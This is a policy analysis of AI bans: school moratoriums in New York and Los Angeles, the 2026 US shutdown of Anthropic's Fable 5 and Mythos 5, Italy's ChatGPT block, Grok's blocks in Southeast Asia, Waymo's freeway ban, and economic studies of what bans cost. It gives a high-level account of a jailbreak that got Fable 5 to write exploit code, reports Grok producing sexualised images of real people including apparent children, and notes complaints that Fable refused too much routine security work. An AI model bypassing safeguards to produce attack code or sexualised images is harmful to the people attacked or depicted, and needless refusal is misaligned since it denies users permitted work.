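Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise called the new rule a "knee-jerk reaction", the phrase Oranje had used in 2023. Brizard spoke before the details were out, and the phrase fits this rule less well than the first, because this time the city had consulted for months and set a date for review. It fits Los Angeles better, where administrators changed the rule without telling the board. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, made a more careful objection. She told Walker that technology benefited pupils with special needs and those learning English, and that schools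 shouldn't give up those benefits. New York's exceptions address most of her concern.

Other critics think the city did too little. Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces complained that the screen limits after second grade were only recommendations and that high-school pupils would be "guinea pigs" in the pilots. Martina Meijer, a teacher who campaigned for the moratorium, wanted it to cover teenagers because some of them turn to chatbots for emotional support, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). The ban on companion chatbots already addresses some of that risk at school. Keri Rodrigues of the National Parents Union objected that parents had been promised a voice and "got a policy handed to them after the fact".

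These groups make a reversal like the one in May 2023 less likely. No parents' movement had formed to defend the first block, so Banks could announce its end in an essay. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any attempt to loosen the 2026 rules. That opposition could stop a chancellor who is enthusiastic about AI from undoing a good policy, but it could also keep a bad policy in place after the evidence no longer supports it.

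### What do the learning studies support?

A field experiment in a Turkish high school gives some support to the fear behind the first block. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils different kinds of help while they practised maths. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers. They improved even more during practice and did about as well on the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

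So New York may have been right in 2023 that an unrestricted chatbot could weaken learning, although it had no evidence at the time. The study also suggests that a tool's design matters a great deal. New York's high-school pilots reflect this by excluding general chatbots and using tools that leave the thinking to the pupil. Its rule for younger pupils blocks well-designed AI tutors along with poorly designed ones.

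Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had different results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. The strongest pupils gained most, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, the learning platform Khan Academy produced similar small gains with and without an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (August 2026), by Philip Oreopoulos and Low, reported that pupils seldom used the tutor. At a US university, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. They published *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* in October, after both cities had acted.

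The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the trials were very different. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions. In Tennessee, using the tutor was optional, and pupils mostly ignored it. At the university, the students were adults, and some may have used the tutor to finish the work faster, as the Turkish pupils apparently did with the plain chatbot. That last explanation is a guess, but worth testing.

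Tennessee is the closest match to New York's middle schools, and the evidence from there suggests that pupils will lose little from a year without AI tutors. The Sierra Leone trial suggests that they might lose a lot, if its result carried over to a rich city with many other sources of help. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for younger pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. The Sierra Leone trial falls under that exception, since Google was reporting on its own product. That is a good reason to want an independent repeat, but the result still counts as evidence because the trial was randomised.

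None of the three trials tested software that teaches six-year-olds to read by talking with them, the use that upset many parents. With so little evidence, a one-year pause for small children is easy to defend. The case is weaker for seventh and eighth graders, who are close in age to the pupils in the high-school pilots and for whom a supervised trial would be just as feasible.

### What will New York measure?

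The city has promised to study the moratorium and the pilots but has published few details. The advisory coalition will assess both and is due to report in April 2027. The school system is developing what Samuels calls a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, and Mamdani mentioned feedback from principals, teachers and pupils. The city has not named a test score or any other outcome that would lead it to extend or end the moratorium. Members of the coalition that campaigned for the moratorium complained that the city had no metrics for judging tools.

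The effect of the moratorium will be hard to measure. City officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), so nobody can say how much the rule changed. Every school through eighth grade came under the moratorium at once, so the city has no similar schools of its own to compare them with. The screen limits began at the same time, so a rise or fall in reading scores could be due to either policy. New York State usually tests pupils in grades 3 to 8 in the spring and publishes the results months later, so the coalition will probably have to write its recommendations without them.

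Los Angeles is better placed to measure use, though perhaps not learning. A district official told Dale that the district's filtering software records the time pupils spend on each app "to the second". The district plans to share the figures with families and the board.

New York could still get reliable evidence from its high schools on whether AI tools help pupils. Places in the pilots are limited and any high school can apply, so if too many do, the city could choose among them by lottery and compare the schools that won places with those that didn't. It plans instead to review applications case by case, which will favour schools that already have keen and well-organised teachers. Their pupils may do well with the tools, but the city won't be able to tell whether the tools were the reason.

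## What happened when governments pulled AI systems after an alarm?

A company or school that bans an AI system affects only its own staff or pupils, but a government can take the system away from everyone, including people abroad, until the developer satisfies officials. The United States did this to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 and lifted the restriction 18 days later.

### From Mythos to an executive order

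In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack on its own. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, and later to about 40 more, to let them repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to Bailey (2026), *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*.

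The Trump administration cancelled its predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025 and had little to put in its place. In mid-April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One worry was that hackers could use an AI model to break into the financial system, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026).

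On May 5 Politico reported that the White House was circulating a draft order that included a review of the most capable models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested that developers release models only after they had "been proven safe. Just like an FDA drug." Wiles retracted the idea that evening, saying the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

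Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical one in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing. An earlier version reportedly would have set the access limit at 90 days, but lobbyists got it shortened, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

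Anthropic released its next model a week after Trump signed. The government had neither the test nor the framework yet.

### The 90-minute deadline

Anthropic released the new model in two versions on June 9. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

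Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model pointed out flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent.

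Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, but the rule that followed a day later applied to only one developer. At least five other companies also called officials to raise the alarm that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so the warning is hard to explain as an attack on a rival.

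The two sides give different accounts of Friday, June 12. Officials told reporters that they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and turned to export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and mentioned a national security threat without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model.

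American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered visitors, immigrants and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Although the rule was conditional, its effect was a blanket ban, and Lutnick set no end date.

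### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's case the next day in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quoted and summarised. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, "Dario refused" (also quoted in New Kerala, 2026), and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the control. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had paused access.

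Both sides agree that Amodei declined to pull the model, but they disagree about whether he was right. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had found one narrow bypass, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt every developer's releases. It then spent two weeks testing the claim with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reported that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

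Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar view. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post quoted in *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026). She thought the researchers had asked questions that people need to ask when defending a system, and that blocking such questions would hurt national defence.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and chose to show Moussouris the report, but the government has published no evidence against the conclusion. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in the report as nothing new, "by all accounts". On this evidence, the demonstration revealed very little danger. Running the same requests through weaker models is the right test, because an attacker could have used those models instead.

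The test can't rule out that a different prompt would have unlocked much more, and that possibility alarmed officials. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced them that people would soon bypass the safeguards on Fable's more dangerous abilities. They were reacting to the finding's signal value, the warning it seemed to give of worse to come. A bypass found in two days would have been an ominous sign if Anthropic had promised there were none, but it had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow ones. Thousands of hours of testing by the company, outside groups and two governments had not found a broad one. One more narrow bypass should therefore have changed officials' estimate of the risk only slightly.

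There is still a decent argument for a short pause. If a broad bypass had existed, attackers could have used it while experts were checking, and some of the damage would have been permanent. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Even so, an official who believed the report on June 12 would have had a good reason to want the model offline for the weekend.

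An 18-day shutdown is much harder to justify. Comparing Fable with weaker models on one report's examples does not take long, and the Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People who used the models for defence also lost them. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable before the shutdown. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were also insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no current model can have.

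Anthropic might have avoided the order by taking Fable offline itself for two or three days. That would have conceded a principle the company cared about, but it would have hurt customers far less.

### A grudge, or a fear of hackers?

Many critics doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would favour it. In early 2026 the Defense Department asked for the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Anthropic is challenging it in court.

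The AI newsletter Transformer suspected, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government encouraged such speculation by never publishing the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

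Some of the evidence doesn't fit the explanation that the administration acted on a grudge. In April, both sides had tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of the relationship. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to get access to Mythos. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit nine days earlier, so hostility to the company can't explain that request.

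OpenAI got a polite request, while Anthropic got a legal order backed by criminal penalties. The difference looks like favouritism, but Anthropic had also already refused a request, and Fable was already in public use, whereas OpenAI could delay a launch.

A third explanation concerns who had access to Mythos. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations to the 111 already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable.

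If the Post is right, the jailbreak gave officials an occasion to do something some of them already wanted. This would explain why such a weak finding had such a large effect. It would also explain why they used export controls, a tool for keeping technology from foreigners, against a problem that had nothing to do with nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts. The feud probably made officials less willing to believe Anthropic when it called the finding minor, and perhaps made Amodei less willing to do them a favour. It is impossible to say how much the feud contributed without the government's internal records.

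### What the government got in return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

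The suspension led to one technical change. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers did not think the original version was badly protected.

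So it is doubtful that the order improved security overall. It took away a technique that gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model, along with some legitimate help for programmers and defenders. Before the order, security professionals were already complaining that Fable refused too much routine work.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Lutnick described the terms more broadly, writing that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones (quoted in Rinehart 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*).

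These promises probably matter more than the classifier, since keeping them could reveal a dangerous ability before release. The order doesn't fully explain them, because Anthropic had been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years, and on June 10, two days before the shutdown, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts.

### Licensing without a law

The larger effect was on every other developer. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. OpenAI waited until July 8, when the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two of the leading developers had now needed permission within a month, whereas companies had previously been free to release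 models when they chose.

People at think tanks on the left and right describe the result in similar terms. The left-leaning Center for American Progress said the framework was voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the system a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. Rinehart, at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, wrote of an "ad hoc licensing regime". Trump had expressly declined to authorise a licensing regime in his June 2 order.

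The pressure can fairly be called licensing, but an ordinary licensing system has published standards and a way to appeal. The White House finished its framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

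The legal basis is uncertain too. The most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed these powers for publicly available AI services. Anthropic complied, and no court has settled the question.

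Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking." He noted that the same officials were allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chatham House pointed out that the European Union had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, then lost that access days later. Politicians in France and Britain saw the shutdown as proof that their countries depended on technology that Washington could switch off overnight.

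The order may also have made future warnings less likely. Anthropic had told the government about Mythos's abilities, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought other developers would conclude that candour had backfired and share less. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue similarly in *The Next Mythos Moments* that, with no duty to report, executives who discovered dangerous biological abilities in an unreleased model "might think twice" about approaching officials. That would be a serious problem, because the government hears about most such dangers from developers.

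Fewer people defend the action, but they have a point about who raised the alarm. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research and a critic of regulation, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the shutdown, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that the model's abilities were dangerous, so it can't be very surprised that they reacted strongly to a hole in its safeguards. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent process.

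Leicht and Phillips-Robins blame a lack of preparation. Officials without trained evaluators or agreed standards have few options between accepting a risk and cracking down on it. Lutnick was in roughly that position on June 12. The voluntary framework did not exist, Amodei had refused a request, and export controls were available the same afternoon. A power to suspend one model for 72 hours while CAISI tested it would have suited the problem much better, but Congress had never created one.

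### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used existing law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, so once again a narrower rule led to a shutdown for all users.

Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante mentioned the leak, but its main complaints were that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models, told them too little about it, produced false statements about real people, and did not check users' ages although its own terms excluded children under 13. These complaints concerned how the service normally worked, so the leak may explain the timing of the order better than its content.

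On April 11 the Garante set out its conditions, and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data;
- choose a valid legal basis for training on those data;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted;
- ask users to confirm their age.

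A public information campaign and a proper age-verification system could follow later. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks.

OpenAI met most of these conditions. It explained its use of data more fully and offered Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, though children could still lie about their age. It said it could not yet correct false statements reliably and offered to delete them instead. The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal.

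The authority won these modest gains in under a month, and they reached beyond Italy. Whether they were worth what Italians lost in the meantime depends partly on effects that economists have since measured. The procedure was much better than Washington's because the Garante published its reasons on the first day and its conditions 12 days later, so OpenAI knew what it had to do and outsiders could judge whether it had complied. No other European regulator suspended ChatGPT, but in April Europe's regulators set up a joint task force to examine it.

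A suspension of this kind works only if the developer wants to come back. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The companies behind DeepSeek had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, so the Garante could block the service but had little leverage over them.

### Grok in Southeast Asia, 2026

Governments that blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were responding to harm that was already happening. From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

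Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed in mid-January. Malaysia's communications regulator had first sent X and xAI two notices asking for effective safeguards. It found that the companies' replies relied mainly on user reports of harmful images, which do little to help a woman whose picture has already spread.

On January 9, the day before the first block, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not stop subscribers from doing so. In mid-January, xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would block such images in places where they were illegal. The Philippines restored access within about a week of its block, Malaysia on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1. Indonesia did so on the condition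 that it would monitor Grok and block it again if the violations resumed.

The three governments got a public change in the product and written assurances. It is unclear how much of that was their own doing, because Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation on January 12 and California's attorney general opened another two days later. A fine in Britain or a lawsuit in California threatened xAI far more than losing three markets where it earned less. The blocks may have added to the pressure by showing that governments were willing to act within days.

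The promised fix was also incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok in January, after xAI announced the limits, and still got sexualised images for most of their requests, including some where they told it that the person did not consent. Users could also easily get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which made them appear to be in another country.

Even so, a quick block was easier to defend here than in the Fable case. Officials didn't have to guess what Grok might do, because the images were public and each had a victim. Many other chatbots remained available, so ordinary users lost little. The policy was weakest at its end, when Malaysia and the Philippines let Grok back mainly on the company's assurances. A few dozen test requests would have shown whether the company was keeping its promises.

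### Waymo on California's freeways, 2026

California acted much more narrowly against Waymo, Google's sister company that runs driverless taxis. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

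Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Given that figure, the freeway ban can look like a clear case of one vivid event outweighing the statistics.

But the record is an average over millions of miles, most of them on city streets, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave at freeway closures, which they rarely meet. A car that drives among road workers could kill several people, and one that ignores a police roadblock could do so while officers are dealing with another emergency. All the cars run the same software, so a mistake by several of them at one closure suggests that the rest would make it too. Generalising from a few failures to the whole fleet is therefore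 reasonable, whereas it was not for the state benefit calculators in Longoni and colleagues' experiments.

The freeway ban also left most of Waymo's service running. Passengers who took a slower Waymo through city streets lost some time. Some of those who drove themselves or hired a human driver may have been at greater risk, as Americans were when they switched from flying to driving in 2001. Freeways are safer per mile than city streets for human drivers, so the added risk is probably small over a few weeks, but it would grow if the ban lasted for years.

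Waymo's pause went further than the state's order, covering freeways outside California as well. By the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A driverless car recall usually means changing the software, and a regulator can check the change by sending the cars to a staged road closure and watching what they do.

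## Do bans stop the use, and what do they cost?

Few institutions that banned an AI tool measured the ban's effects. The best evidence comes from Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023. Because the block was unexpected and people in neighbouring countries kept their access, economists could compare Italians with their neighbours before and after it.

### What Italian programmers lost

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public, time-stamped records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow about 8,000 users. Roughly 1,800 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to publish a release, a finished version of a program for others to install. The difference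 was not significant over the next three working days. Users who listed no organisation were unaffected throughout.

The paper's summary describes this as a fall of around 50% in output, but the drop was small in absolute terms. Only about 2.4% of the affiliated users published a release on a typical day, so halving that rate among about 960 Italians means about a dozen fewer people publishing on a given day. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

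The economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, except that these users resolved fewer of the bug reports and requests attached to their projects. Without ChatGPT, Italian users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23%. The economists suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty, but say it may simply have distracted them.

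A longer study points the other way. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the four-week block, then recovered. Among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2%, while more experienced users had no significant loss. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

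Beginners gained from the block in one study and lost the most in the other. Bonabi and colleagues fairly argue that four days are too short to judge software work, but that can't fully explain the difference. They estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week alone, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in the same week. The studies also defined beginners differently and used different comparison countries. The loss was probably between zero and 6%, and the effect on beginners is unsettled. Even a 6.4% loss over four weeks is little more than one working day per programmer.

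### Shares, analysts and traders

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the share prices of 228 listed Italian firms with those of 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and in Britain, matched by industry, size and profitability. Firms counted as exposed to ChatGPT if they worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services. During the block, shares in exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse, after allowing for how similar firms did abroad and how other firms did in Italy. Smaller and younger firms did about 7% worse. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, perhaps because some firms gained from a pause in competition while others lost.

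A fall of 9% is far too large to represent four weeks of lost work. If a firm's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, losing all its profit for four weeks would cut its value by about 0.5%. Investors must have been worried about something more lasting, such as stricter Italian rules on AI, or reacting to other bad news for the same firms. Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since the shares had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. They also checked whether these firms simply react more to any bad news about Italy, and found that exposed firms did no worse than others when Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022. Even so, the 9% fall is a poor measure of what the block cost.

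In a later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues made a better comparison, between financial analysts in Italy and analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies. Based on software that detects AI-written text, the Italian analysts appeared to use AI less during the block. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate.

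Much shorter interruptions also affected investors. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines ChatGPT outages during American trading hours. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) reports eight between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, with trading volume about 10% lower than average during them. The drop began about half an hour into an outage, and professional investors cut back more than private ones. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) reports that private investors' trading fell by 5.6% during outages. Less trading does not necessarily harm anyone, and an outage ends before people have much time to find a substitute, so these figures are a better guide to the first hours of a ban than to its effects months later.

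### Losing one model out of many

A block on ChatGPT in 2023 left most people without a chatbot of similar quality, but by 2026 they could usually switch to another one. In June 2026, an American government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used the model in the three days it was available and compared them with 8,908 who had used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

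Before the shutdown, Fable's users named it in 82% of the code changes they proposed. During the shutdown, that share fell to under 1%, and most users moved to Opus 4.8. After Anthropic restored the model, they named it in only 27% of their changes. The share of their changes that went into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable than without it, but the margin of error ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may have been zero. They proposed slightly more changes per day during the shutdown than before Fable's release.

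Hua's measure could easily miss a benefit. In a sample of the changes, programmers had approved 95% of the accepted ones themselves, and about 93% of proposals were already succeeding before Fable existed, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. Fable may have let people attempt harder work or write code that needed fewer repairs later. The study also leaves out the security teams that used Anthropic's models to find flaws before attackers did. But for everyday programming, losing one model for under three weeks seems to have done very little harm. A company that bans a single AI agent but lets staff use an established rival probably loses little too.

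### How many people get round a ban?

Fable's users could not evade the shutdown, because Anthropic had switched the model off. A block on a website is much easier to avoid. In Italy, Google searches for virtual private networks jumped on the first working day of the block. Over that week they averaged about 21 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than predicted from the pattern in other EU countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found about 9% more people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing.

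These figures don't measure how many Italians got back into ChatGPT, because people who searched for a tool may not have used it, and few people use Tor at all. Evasion was probably rarer in offices, because many employers forbid such tools on their networks. The drop in AI-written text among Italian analysts is consistent with this.

Workers usually get around a ban by using a personal account or a private phone. Software AG, a German software company, paid for a 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Germany. Half used AI tools their employer had not supplied, and 46% said they would refuse to give the tools up even if their employer banned them. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped pay for the work, published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that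 broke company policy, and 57% said they had hidden their use.

Netskope, which sells software for monitoring company networks, has records of what people do as well as what they say. Its January 2026 report found that 47% of generative AI users at its customers used personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%, with some people using both. This is the best sign that an approved tool draws people away from unapproved ones, although companies that buy monitoring software are not typical, and they may have tightened their rules at the same time.

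All three sponsors sell products or advice that look more valuable if shadow AI is common. More seriously, the figures mix employers that ban AI with employers that allow it. Software AG's 46% comes closest to measuring defiance, but people who say they would break a rule may behave differently when their job is at stake.

The evidence on pupils is thinner. The Pew Research Center found in autumn 2024 that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, up from 13% a year earlier. A year later, 64% used some kind of chatbot. These figures suggest that AI is easy to reach outside class, but Pew did not report them separately for pupils whose schools blocked the tools, so they don't show how many pupils turn to it at home because of a block.

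### When a ban moves the data somewhere worse

If a company bans a chatbot it already supplies, an employee with a deadline may paste a work document into a free account on her own phone, where neither the vendor's contract nor the company's controls apply. Personal accounts also store old conversations, protected by whatever password the owner chose. In June 2023 the security firm Group-IB reported finding saved ChatGPT logins on more than 100,000 devices infected with password-stealing software.

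A ban reduces the expected number of leaks if s × k is less than 1, where s is the share of use that moves to personal accounts and k is how many times as risky each of those uses is as an approved one. If 46% of use continued on personal accounts, as Software AG's survey might suggest, that use would have to be more than about 2.2 times as risky as approved use for the ban to increase expected leaks.

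Displacement is therefore a strong argument against banning a tool that a company already controls, but a weak one against the first bans of 2023. Employees were already typing into public accounts then, so k was about 1 and any fall in use reduced the exposure. Moving work to a phone also takes effort, so an employee might retype a question on her own phone but is unlikely to retype a thousand lines of source code.

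IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2025, which IBM paid for and the Ponemon Institute researched, covered 600 organisations that had suffered breaches. One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI, meaning AI used without the employer's approval. Breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. But an organisation that loses track of its employees' software is probably careless about security in other ways, so the difference may not all be due to AI. The figures also don't show whether the organisations with the most shadow AI had banned AI.

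### What a ban may prevent

Samsung's chip division allowed ChatGPT while its phone division kept blocking it. All three reported leaks came from the chip division after the change. This rough comparison suggests the block worked, but the phone division may not have looked as hard for leaks, and nobody knows what the leaks cost.

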